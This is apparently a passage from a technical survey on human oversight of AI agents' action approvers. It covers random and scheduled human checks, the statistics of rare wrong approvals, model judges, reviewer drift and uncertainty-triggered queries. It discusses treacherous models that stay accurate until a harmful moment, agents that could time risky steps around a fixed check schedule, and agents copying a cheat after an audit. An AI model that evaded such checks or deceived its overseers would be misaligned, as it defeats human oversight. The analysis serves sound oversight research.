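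The system never waits for the reviewer's answer, so the reviewer can spend hours on it. They could ask the programmer's colleague whether anyone still needs the branches on the server, which a user facing a permission prompt is unlikely to do. The approver then learns to predict careful answers instead of hurried ones. But, as with DAgger's labels, the answer comes too late to stop the action.

The proposal takes little human time because many systems can share one reviewer. If 10,000 agents each sent 100 actions a day for approval, they would produce a million decisions and about ten checks a day, so one person could spend most of an hour on each check.

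Christiano gives two reasons to keep the probability of a human check above zero. The first is to keep people in practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. He considers this a weak requirement because it applies to each person, not each machine. The second is that checks provide training data. A model with enough general knowledge about people can predict many objections, just as someone told "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them. But even this model needs some contact with the overseer to learn how that person will judge its decisions, and a weaker model may be able to learn this only by querying the overseer regularly.

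He also suggests a way to test whether a model should replace a person. Developers would record the context of some decisions, have people deliberate over them at length, and see whether the model or a person working at normal speed comes closer to the verdict they reach. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands was a rough version of this test. The model easily outperformed people, but the right answers were obvious to anyone who looked. Ambiguous requests would make a harder and more useful test.

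### Why the draw has to be random

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes a system that makes each decision before a random draw determines whether a person will label it. If the system can't predict the draw, the labelled decisions are a random sample of all its decisions, so its training data can't differ noticeably from the cases it handles in use.

Random checks remove the measurement gap that produced the T²ε bound. That bound used an ε measured in sessions that a person supervised, whereas random checks measure ε in the states the approver itself reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. If developers retrain the agent, new checks automatically cover its new proposals.

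A fixed schedule offers no such guarantee. Suppose people review every 50th action and the log shows how many actions the agent has taken. Training could then unintentionally favour an agent that does its riskiest work at other steps. A schedule can also match a repeating pattern in the work. If an agent runs its tests after every ten actions, the reviewer may see little except test commands.

Christiano doesn't expect most developers to need anything this strict, and he would be surprised if researchers ever had to make the draw with a cryptographic random number generator. He values the argument because it shows that a method with fairly little overhead would still work in extreme cases.

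### Repairing damage

A person checking the model's decisions can repair damage, supply a label for later training, or help measure how often the model errs. Random checks suit labelling and measurement, but scheduled checks are better for repair.

In the worked example, the approver wrongly allows a share h = 0.00017 of the actions it reviews. If each harm lasts to the end of the session, the total cost is about hT²/2, or 85 over 1,000 actions. Now suppose a person inspects the repository and the server every k steps and undoes any damage. A harm that starts at a random point between two inspections lasts k/2 steps on average, and a session has hT harms on average, so the total is about

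hT × k/2 = hkT/2.

With an inspection every 50 steps, this comes to about 4, and doubling the session length doubles the total instead of quadrupling it.

If inspections came at random times, the total harm would be about twice as large, at about 8.5. With a 1-in-50 chance of an inspection at every step, a harm would last 50 steps on average, because some gaps between inspections are long and more harms start in the long ones.

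For this to work, the person has to inspect the state of the repository and the server rather than a sample of decisions. Someone who reviews one randomly chosen action in 50 will find only one in 50 of the wrong approvals. Even if they undo each one they find immediately, the total falls only from 85 to about 83.

The formula also assumes that inspections find every harm. If each inspection had a 50% chance of finding a given harm, the total would be about 12 instead of 4. It would be about 62 if the chance were 5%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked planted commands late in their sessions.

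How often to inspect depends on the loss each inspection causes. If an inspection causes a loss of c, and a harm causes a loss of 1 per step, the total loss is hkT/2 + cT/k, which is lowest when k = √(2c/h). For c = 1, the best interval is about 108 steps. Because of the square root, an approver that made a hundredth as many wrong approvals would still need a tenth as many inspections.

Some harms can't be undone, such as an email that a customer has already read or a deleted branch that nobody has a copy of. Inspections can also limit how much a wrong approval influences later ones, but noting the correction in the log may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, most agents still copied a cheat after the log showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Removing the entry or restarting the agent from a clean log is probably safer.

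### Labels and the arithmetic of rare errors

Each human check adds a label to the training data, as in DAgger. The label can improve later decisions but not the session it came from. Random checks rarely include a wrong approval, so their labels provide little training signal about the approver's worst mistakes.

Measuring the rate of wrong approvals has the same difficulty. If the true rate is r, the chance that people check n randomly chosen decisions and find no wrong approvals is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so finding none rules out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.01 takes 300 checks with no wrong approvals, and ruling out rates above 0.00017 takes about 17,600.

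An approver whose true wrong-approval rate was exactly 0.00017 would nearly always fail this test, because 17,600 labels would contain three wrong approvals on average. An approver with a tenth of that rate would have about a 74% chance of producing a sample with no wrong approvals.

The table shows what different check rates mean for an approver that makes one wrong approval per 5,900 decisions.

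| Share of decisions checked | Decisions per wrong approval found | Wrong approvals made for each one found | Decisions needed for 17,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58,800 | 10 | 176,000 |
| 1% | 588,000 | 100 | 1.76 million |
| 0.001% | 588 million | 100,000 | 1.76 billion |

By the same arithmetic, random checks need far fewer samples when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that AI companies audit a sample of their automated research each quarter. If 25% of the audited items would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 0.00017, the same confidence would take about 27,000 audits. When failure rates are low, the proposal relies on warning signs to decide what to audit.

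Random checks of a practical size therefore limit the average error rate but not the risk of a rare disaster. If one in a hundred wrong approvals wiped out a database, this would happen about once every 588,000 decisions, but a 1% audit would find such a case only about once every 59 million decisions.

*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a similar result about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. As a model's errors become rarer, the effort needed to verify its calibration grows without limit, so better models are harder to audit. In the worst case, signals that come only from models, such as another model's verdict or a model's agreement with itself, can't replace true labels.

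### Checking some actions more often

Developers can find more errors with the same number of labels by checking dangerous kinds of action more often. They can still estimate the total number of wrong approvals if they know each action's chance of being checked. For example, if people check half of all deletions and one in a thousand other actions, each wrong approval they find counts as two among the deletions and as 1,000 among the other actions. The estimate is right on average, but a single wrong approval found among the other actions will dominate it.

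The estimate leaves out any action that had no chance of being checked by a person. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) formally requires that, in tests where an inexpensive model labels most cases, every true failure has some minimum chance of a human audit.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses expert labels from a pilot to decide which AI answers an organisation can release without review. The method tests several candidate rules and picks the one that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit, with a stated probability of exceeding that limit. The experts have to label the answers that each rule would release. A sample of all proposed actions can therefore certify an approver's threshold only if it includes many actions that would pass it.

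A more ambitious approach makes failures common enough to count. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates of failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from a single batch of 1,024 labelled outputs, and nearly all the estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. A random sample of 1,024 ordinary outputs usually contained no failures. However, estimates that relied on reweighting could be far too low or far too high when the batch covered the original failures poorly. Applying this method to an approver would also require a way to make failures more common over a whole session, where the agent's proposals depend on earlier approvals.

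### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

Another way to save labels is to have a second model, a *judge*, review every logged decision and use people only to correct the judge's average. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled cases + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled cases.

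Suppose a judge marks 3% of 100,000 approvals as wrong. People label another 1,000 approvals, drawn at random from the same sessions, and find that 12 are wrong, while the judge marks 32 of the same 1,000 as wrong. The judge therefore overcounts by 20 in 1,000, or two percentage points. Subtracting that from 3% gives a corrected estimate of 1%.

This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is. Its precision depends on how much the difference between the judge's label and the human label varies from case to case. If the judge nearly always agrees with people, the difference is nearly always zero, and a small sample is enough to estimate it. If the judge is poor, the simple formula can be less precise than the human labels alone, so later versions of the formula give the judge less weight, or none.

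Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several such corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They kept 10% of the human choices and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge every comparison. For some combinations of judge and model, the uncorrected 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits. With the best corrections, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

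But their intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges, which were weak, seem to have added no precision. In another test, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of 39,716 comparisons.

### The limit on what a judge can save

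Better statistics can't get round this problem. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the best unbiased correction can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. This holds for yes-or-no labels on a random sample, no matter how many cases the judge reviews. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

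When errors are rare, ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the approver. The judge's mistakes are the approver's errors it misses plus its false alarms. The approver's errors are the ones the judge misses plus the ones it catches. The judge must therefore raise at least as many false alarms as it catches errors, so at most half of its alarms are real. For rare errors, ρ² is about the share of errors the judge catches multiplied by the share of its alarms that are real, so it is also at most one half.

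In the worked example, the saving is far smaller. Even a judge that catches 90% of wrong approvals and raises a false alarm on 1% of other decisions would reduce the number of human labels by just over 1%. Wrong approvals are so rare that more than 98% of the judge's alarms would be false, which makes ρ² about 0.013.

Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge that agrees with people 99% of the time can be off by up to one percentage point in either direction, about 60 times the rate of wrong approvals in the example. In their experiments on question answering and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

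The limit rises when judging is easier than acting. If a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the limit goes from 2 to 20. A judge that reads a finished session has some advantage over the approver, because it can see that the build failed after the branches disappeared. Sampling some groups of cases separately can also help, but for the strongest models it rarely saved more than a factor of two compared with the same sampling without a judge.

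A larger saving is possible for other quantities. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* concerns the chance that a system will fail in a way its testers haven't seen. With a tolerance of 0.1, the PPI version needed 896 true labels on average, compared with 3,045 when all labels were true ones. That tolerance is hundreds of times larger than the error rate in the worked example.

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that earlier answers don't affect which cases people label next. A team that checks more deletions after finding a bad one breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer versions of PPI that allow for it. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when labelled and unlabelled cases come from different distributions, as they would if a team reused labels from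 before the agent's last update.

### Two systems with regular human samples

Netflix uses models to approve or reject the short texts that explain why it recommends a film or series. The models review hundreds of thousands of texts a week (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). A rejected text goes back, with the reason, to the model that wrote it for up to three revisions. If it still fails, the system drops it.

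Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts. The sample includes texts that passed at once, texts that passed after revision and texts that the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles. Wrong denials can only be found among the dropped texts. The raters' majority counts as the correct answer, and the judge triggers an alert if it scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure.

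No alert occurred in a five-week test, so the automatic retuning that an alert triggers has never run in live use. The lack of alerts is limited reassurance, because even a sample of 300 with no errors would rule out only error rates above 1%. The standard also becomes more lenient when raters disagree more. Kong and colleagues intend this, so that the judge isn't penalised for hard cases, but careless raters would also loosen it.

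The reviewers were most useful for finding problems that the measures missed. Some texts compared two stand-up specials that had the same labels but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every requirement but were still confusing. The judge's agreement with the raters could stay high despite these problems, because both applied guidelines that didn't mention them. In response, the staff rewrote the guidelines.

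Meta's experience shows how long a poor judge can go unnoticed. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges that assess customer conversations with companies' AI agents. The paper scores each judge by its *net detection rate*, the share of real defects it flags minus the share of sound cases it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags at random scores 0. By the same measure, Claude Code's classifier scored about 0.83 on Anthropic's tests and 0.09 on Yang and colleagues' deliberately vague tasks.

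The judges had been in production for over a year before anyone compared them with independently audited human labels from live conversations. They scored −0.022, no better than chance, on whether the agent had failed at something it could have done. Tests of the individual components had all looked acceptable, and people working alongside the judges had been compensating for the judges' errors. In later audits the score rose to 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.550, compared with 0.611 for people assisted by the judge.

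A low score also makes it harder to see changes in the system being judged. If the judge's two rates stay fixed, the measured change in the defect rate equals the true change multiplied by the net detection rate. At a net detection rate of 0.55, a rise of ten percentage points in the defect rate is measured as a rise of 5.5 points. At the original score, it would have been measured as a fall of 0.2 points.

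At Meta, a person first labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's answer, so the judge can't influence them. A stronger reviewer settles disagreements, and top annotators audit a sample of those decisions. The company also adds cases with known answers to the reviewers' queue without telling them, which is a practical way to meet Christiano's requirement of keeping people sharp. Regular tests with known answers led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments.

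Over a further ten weeks, the scores were mostly flat, and the judge lost some of its gains in spotting information that the business had never supplied. The human labels then matched the audit labels completely, which Luo and Gao regard as a loss of measurement rather than perfect performance. They also had to revise some of the expert labels. Guidelines, judges, reviewers and samples all changed during the study, so it can't show which change helped.

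### When the people change

A check compares the model with a person at a particular time. If agreement falls, the model may have got worse, or the person may have changed their standards.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, designed a study to separate the two. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but nobody told the researchers it would return. Between rounds, the team fitted an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to pick the AI-generated ideas for the second.

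The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10, but the score for the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each researcher's own shift, the new ideas scored 0.156 points lower. The raw gain alone would normally have counted as a success for the fitted evaluator.

Both results are uncertain. The 0.44-point rise wasn't statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45. Repeating a single idea per person gives a noisy measure, since one researcher's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the team could confidently call the change real. The study therefore doesn't prove that standards rose, but the apparent gain was too small to distinguish from a change in the raters. Researchers were also only moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.586 between their two ratings of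 the same idea, in a form that also penalises overall shifts. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some items in every round. For an approver, developers could put a fixed set of old cases into the reviewers' queue each round. If reviewers' overall agreement with the approver falls from 97% to 94%, and their agreement on the old cases also falls by three points while the approver's verdicts on those cases stay the same, the reviewers have probably changed. Several old cases per reviewer would be better than one, and reviewers mustn't recognise them.

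When the reviewers' decisions change, developers have to decide whether the approver should change with them. It should if the company has adopted a stricter policy on deletions. Christiano sees it as an advantage of his proposal that the predicted answer can change with circumstances. But if the reviewers are just tired, copying them would make the approver worse, even though its rate of agreement with them would go up.

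Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, address tiredness in systems that either answer a question or pass it to an expert. Such systems usually treat the expert's accuracy as fixed, but in one workshop they cite, 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their method predicts the expert's accuracy from the time and the expert's results on recent cases, and passes on fewer cases when the predicted accuracy is low.

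The researchers tested the method on simple image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Accuracy increased from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator who declined most sharply, and by about 2 and 1 points for the others. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. The method also did better on chest X-rays, but in that test the researchers had exaggerated the expert's decline to make the differences between methods easier to see.

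Most of the benefit came from knowing when experts tend to tire. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Random checks are easy to schedule around fatigue, because a reviewer who doesn't have to answer immediately can leave the case until the next morning. The sample stays random as long as the draw alone determines which cases the reviewer gets.

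Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system could collect it only on cases it sent to the expert. Mou and colleagues point out that once a system stops sending cases to an expert, it can't detect when the expert's performance recovers, and they suggest sending an occasional case to check. This requires a correct answer to compare with the expert's. Image labeling tasks have one, but for many approvals the only available standard is another person's more careful judgment.

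## Human queries triggered by uncertainty

An approver can also refer an action to a person whenever its prediction of that person's answer is uncertain. The referral happens before the action runs, so the answer can prevent harm instead of just recording it. With random checks, reviewers spend most of their time on routine actions, such as listing branches. Queries triggered by uncertainty could focus that time on the few actions that matter.

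In the worked example, the approver makes 0.17 wrong approvals per 1,000 actions on average. Suppose it refers to a person the 1% of actions it is least confident about, and these include 80% of the actions it would otherwise wrongly approve. If the person answers correctly, these ten questions reduce wrong approvals to 0.034. Ten questions about randomly chosen actions would reduce them only to 0.168. This advantage depends entirely on the assumed 80%, and if the approver is as confident about its wrong approvals as about its other decisions, asking when unsure works no better than asking at random.

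### A cautious imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks for help when its models of a person disagree. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't need sessions that developers can restart. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients, because nobody can restart a relationship with a client after a bad message. For an approver, whose only actions are "allow" and "block", the method works as follows:

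1. List candidate models of the person. Each gives a probability for "allow" and "block" at every step, based on the whole history so far. Give each model a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Whenever the person makes a decision, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that decision, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The approver's own decisions don't count, so it never learns from itself.
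3. Rank the models by weight. Retain a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller α retains more models.
4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any retained model gives it. Take the action with that probability.
5. Ask the person with whatever probability is left over, and do what they say.

In symbols, if π(a) is the probability that model π gives to action a at the current step, the chance of asking is

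θ = 1 − Σₐ minπ π(a),

where the minimum is over the retained models.

This rule measures disagreement between models, not variation in the person's decisions. If every retained model gives a 50% chance that the person would block a command, θ is zero. The approver then chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to block the command. It doesn't ask the person, because an answer wouldn't help it choose between the models.

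### Two models of one programmer

Suppose the approver in the repository example has only two models of the programmer. Under the strict model, which has a starting weight of 0.3, "old branches" means only the local ones. Under the lenient model, which has a starting weight of 0.7, it also includes the branches on the server. With α = 0.01, the approver keeps both models.

| Proposed deletion | Strict model: allow | Lenient model: allow | Approver allows unasked | Approver blocks unasked | Approver asks |
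|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished local branches | 97% | 99% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Branches on the server | 5% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

An approver that used only the likelier model would allow the server deletion 95% of the time, and one that took a weighted average of the two models would allow it 68% of the time. The cautious approver allows it without asking a person only 5% of the time.

Suppose the approver queries the programmer, who blocks the server deletion. The strict model's weight becomes 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and the lenient model's becomes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, or 89% and 11% after rescaling. If the programmer blocks a second server deletion, the lenient model's weight falls to 0.6%, which is below α, so the approver drops the lenient model. From then on, the approver blocks 95% of server deletions without querying the programmer.

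Once only one model is left, the approver also never asks again, because there is no second model to disagree with the first. This is dangerous if the approver has dropped the accurate model. A strict programmer has a 1 in 400 chance of absent-mindedly allowing the first two server deletions, and the approver would then allow 95% of later ones without asking.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the starting weight of the model that correctly describes the person, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of asking tends to zero, in the sense that the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited number of steps is at most

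C = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The approver may keep asking forever, but less and less often.

The correct model is retained at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. For the strict programmer, the chance of ever losing the correct model is therefore at most 3.3%. As long as the correct model is retained, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the person's.

The main theorem covers events that would be unlikely if the person made every decision, and a single step shows why it holds. While the approver retains the correct model, it takes each action without asking with at most the person's own probability. It asks with probability θ, and the person may then choose that action too. The action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the person decided. For the strict programmer and the server deletion, θ is 90%, so the total is 5% + 90% × 5% = 9.5%, nearly double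 the programmer's own 5%. These factors multiply over a session, so the proof requires θ to shrink.

If an event has probability b under the person over t steps, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the correct model is retained is at most about

t²C / (log(t²C/27b))³,

leaving out a smaller term. As b approaches zero, so does the bound. The theorem also requires that the surroundings respond in the same way whether the person or the imitator chose the action.

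Unlike the T²ε theorem, this guarantee needs neither resets nor a cap on how bad an event can be. But its bounds are very weak. In the two-model case, C is about 184 million, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a question at each of the first 184 million decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the bound on the probability of a bad event stays above 1 unless the person would cause that event with a probability below about 10⁻²⁴⁷⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

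### The restaurant simulation

In practice the method can need far fewer questions. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A model of the agent gives each feature a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client, so there are 3¹² (531,441) possible models. A client quits once the agent's choices are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the set that client wants.

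With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 questions per 32,768-step run, across 20 runs. Clients made requests on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked the agent about roughly 4% of requests. No client quit in any run. If all the models started with equal weight, C would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that 487 questions would be enough.

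However, the simulation tests little of what makes long sessions difficult. The researchers put the correct model on the list. They also drew the requests at random, so a poor choice didn't lead to unfamiliar requests later. The simulation shows that the imitator can learn a variable person's habits with few questions, but not that it can handle the consequences of a wrong approval.

### When the correct model is missing

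The theorems require the list of models to include an exact model of the person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, and that they can't offer general guidance on choosing α, which should be well below a starting weight that nobody knows.

In the repository example, suppose the programmer would block the deletion of one local branch because a colleague has asked to keep it. Neither model accounts for this request, so both predict approval. The approver therefore allows the deletion without querying the programmer 97% of the time, and queries them only 2% of the time. Caution about disagreement between models doesn't help when they are all wrong in the same direction.

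The method can handle changes in the person's behavior only if some model on the list describes them. A model can depend on the whole history, so the list could include a model of a programmer who reads the first 20 requests carefully and then starts clicking through. Neither of the two models above includes such a change. Once the approver has settled on the strict model, it also stops asking the person, so it gets no evidence of a change. The random checks described earlier would still provide that evidence.

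The method is also hard to compute. The approver has to update and compare every model on its list. This is easy for half a million sets of 12 numbers, but a realistic list of models of a person would be enormous. Restricting the list to fast programs makes the method computable in principle but not practical.

### How many questions the worst case needs

Michael Cohen presented the method on the AI Alignment Forum as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). *Inner alignment* is the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues what its training rewarded. The worry is *treacherous* models, which predict the person correctly until a false prediction would do great harm.

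Christiano replied with a hard case. Suppose there are N decisions to make and N models, each with weight w = 1/N, and only one model is correct. At one unknown decision, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one bad model predicts a wrong action and the rest of the models predict the right one. The imitator cannot tell in advance which decision is which, so it has to ask the human about all N. The number of questions therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/w. Christiano guessed that w for a realistic model of a human is below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

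Cohen agreed with the conclusion and conceded that the proven bound is even worse, but considered the case far-fetched. He argued that most models disagree with the person about ordinary things, so an early answer might eliminate half of them, and the number of questions would grow only with log(1/w). Christiano doubted that this would continue, because once only competent treacherous models remain, each errs so rarely that ordinary questions no longer eliminate them.

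Christiano also asked about long chains of imitated people, as in his HCH proposal, where an imitated person answers a question by consulting other imitated people, each of whom can consult more. If each link makes a catastrophe 1 + r times as likely as the real person would, the factors multiply. With r = 1%, 100 links give a factor of 2.7, and 1,000 links give about 21,000. Christiano therefore expected that r would need to be as small as 1/N for N links. He also expected the number of questions to the human to grow at least as fast as 1/r, which would mean about one human answer per imitated decision. Cohen doubted that a larger r would be acceptable.

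Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a sketch in which the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of decisions. It assumes a person who always decides the same way in the same situation. Let u be an upper limit on the total starting weight of treacherous models and v a lower limit on the starting weight of the correct one. The predictor answers without asking the person if no remaining model disagrees, or if the models behind that answer outweigh the others by more than u, since the treacherous models can't then have determined which side has more weight. Otherwise it asks the person.

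At first, each question splits the remaining weight almost evenly, so each answer eliminates about half of it. After about log₂(1/u) questions, the remaining weight is about u. Each later question eliminates at least one model of weight v or more, so at most about u/v questions remain. With u = 10⁻⁴ and v = 10⁻⁶, the total is at most about 13 + 100 = 113 questions, regardless of the chain's length.

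Christiano accepted that this settles the matter for such a person and an ideal predictor. His main remaining concern was that u/v might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also pointed out that an approver that waits for answers isn't automatically safe, because many systems might stop and wait at the same moment. A later comment in the thread raised a problem familiar from approvals, which is that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one would have been endorsed by a different harmless model.

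### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A distance measure can replace the list of weighted models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent can ask a *mentor* to show it what to do. Each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Multiplying these chances gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps, and the agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

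The first result is a proof that no method works in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides situations into many groups, so that the agent learns nothing about one group from an answer about another.

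For example, suppose there are 10,000 groups, a million steps and 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the groups never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. In the proof's construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. About 450,000 steps carry that risk, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all of them.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's decisions follow a rule from a class simple enough to learn, and if they carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the second condition *local generalization*. If the agent uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

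Their algorithm learns the mentor's rule from occasional random questions. It also asks whenever the nearest past question with the same proposed action is too far away. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each one small. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret is at most of the order of

(dL/σ) T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T,

where d measures the complexity of the class of rules and σ measures how evenly the situations are spread. The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out other factors. As T grows, the regret and the share of steps with a question both tend to zero.

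An agent can avoid catastrophe without getting work done, and the 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor on the same situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares two separate runs from the same starting point. In this comparison, an agent whose first action traps it in a bad state forever keeps losing reward relative to a mentor who chose the good state. Under some older definitions, its regret would be zero from then on because every later action is equally bad. Comparing separate runs is also the right way to measure drift.

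The 2025 proof splits the lost reward into a part due to worse states and a part due to worse actions in those states. An agent that always avoids catastrophe keeps both small. The total loss is at most of the order of

L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ),

and the number of questions grows with the same power of T. Neither the loss nor the questions grow in proportion to T, even though nobody ever resets the agent.

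The catch is n. The table shows the share of steps with a question over a million steps, using only the powers of T.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The omitted factors could change these shares substantially, but the trend is clear. The log of a coding session would probably need far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as barely sublinear for large n and suggest that starting with recorded data could improve them.

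The agent also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. This is especially hard for approvals, because a distance based on appearance would treat the protected file in Tian and colleagues' experiments as familiar once the agent had asked about its look-alike. A useful measure has to put the two files far apart, so it must already reflect what matters to the person.

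Both papers also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, and they judge the agent only against that mentor, however careless.

### Thresholds for robots

Robotics researchers have used simpler rules, several of which Cohen and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. In one, by Zhang and Cho (2017), a separate model predicts how far the robot's next action will be from the expert's, and the robot queries the expert when the prediction exceeds a threshold. Menda and colleagues (2019) train several imitators, called an *ensemble*, and hand control to the expert when the imitators disagree enough or the proposed action is too far from the expert's.

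Hoque and colleagues (2021) use two thresholds. The robot starts asking a person when the predicted error rises above the higher threshold, and continues until it falls below the lower one. The person gives more answers but is interrupted less often. This method would suit an approver, since a programmer may prefer to answer five questions about the server in one sitting rather than be called back five times.

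These experiments reported good results with few labels, but in environments that restart after a failure. Liu and colleagues object that such rules are heuristic and have no guarantee. In their own rule, the expert takes over during training if the learner's proposed action would lower the expected total reward by more than a threshold c. Let q be the share of states in which this happens, and ε the trained learner's error rate on the cases where the expert stepped in. The learner's loss when it later acts alone is then at most

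cT + qεT².

With T = 100, ε = 0.001, c = 0.01 and q = 5%, the bound is 1.5. With c = 0, the expert makes every decision, q is 1 and the bound returns to T²ε, or 10. A higher threshold allows more small mistakes but reduces the quadratic term. The loss becomes roughly proportional to T if large potential losses are rare enough.

A threshold on expected harm suits an approver better than a threshold on doubt alone. With it, the approver would ask about deleting a server even if it was 98% sure, but not about deleting a local branch that anyone can restore. However, applying the threshold requires knowing the expert's action at each step and estimating the harm the alternative would cause. Developers could use it to decide which logged decisions to train on, but the expert has to act first, so it can't reduce how often a user is asked.

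### Thresholds for language models

A language model gives a probability to every word fragment it writes, and developers can turn these probabilities into an uncertainty score. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model reasons about the next step and proposes an action, and the system calculates the proposal's uncertainty score. If the score is above a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. This design saves computation, but it doesn't test whether people can correct the errors, because the larger model takes the place of a human expert.

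The uncertainty threshold should be based on evidence, and *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) criticises *ReDAct* for choosing it heuristically. Uncertainty scores like those in *ReDAct* correlate with errors, but a developer can't promise a particular error rate without calibrating the scores against known answers. If wrong approvals occur once in 5,900 decisions, calibration would need as many human labels as any other way of measuring such rare errors.

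The least certain cases aren't always the best ones to pass on to a person, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). If the person would do no better than the model on a case, asking wastes a question. Waiting a few steps before asking may show whether help is needed, but an irreversible action in the meantime can remove options that asking earlier would have kept open.

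The survey distinguishes handing over a decision from asking for information. An agent that asks what "old branches" means stays in control and can apply the answer to many later steps. The best question is the one whose answer is expected to change the decision most, and it is worth asking only if that benefit outweighs the interruption. For the approvers that Yang and colleagues tested, a question about the limits of the job would probably have been more useful than a request to approve one command, because a stated rule prevented most of the mistakes.

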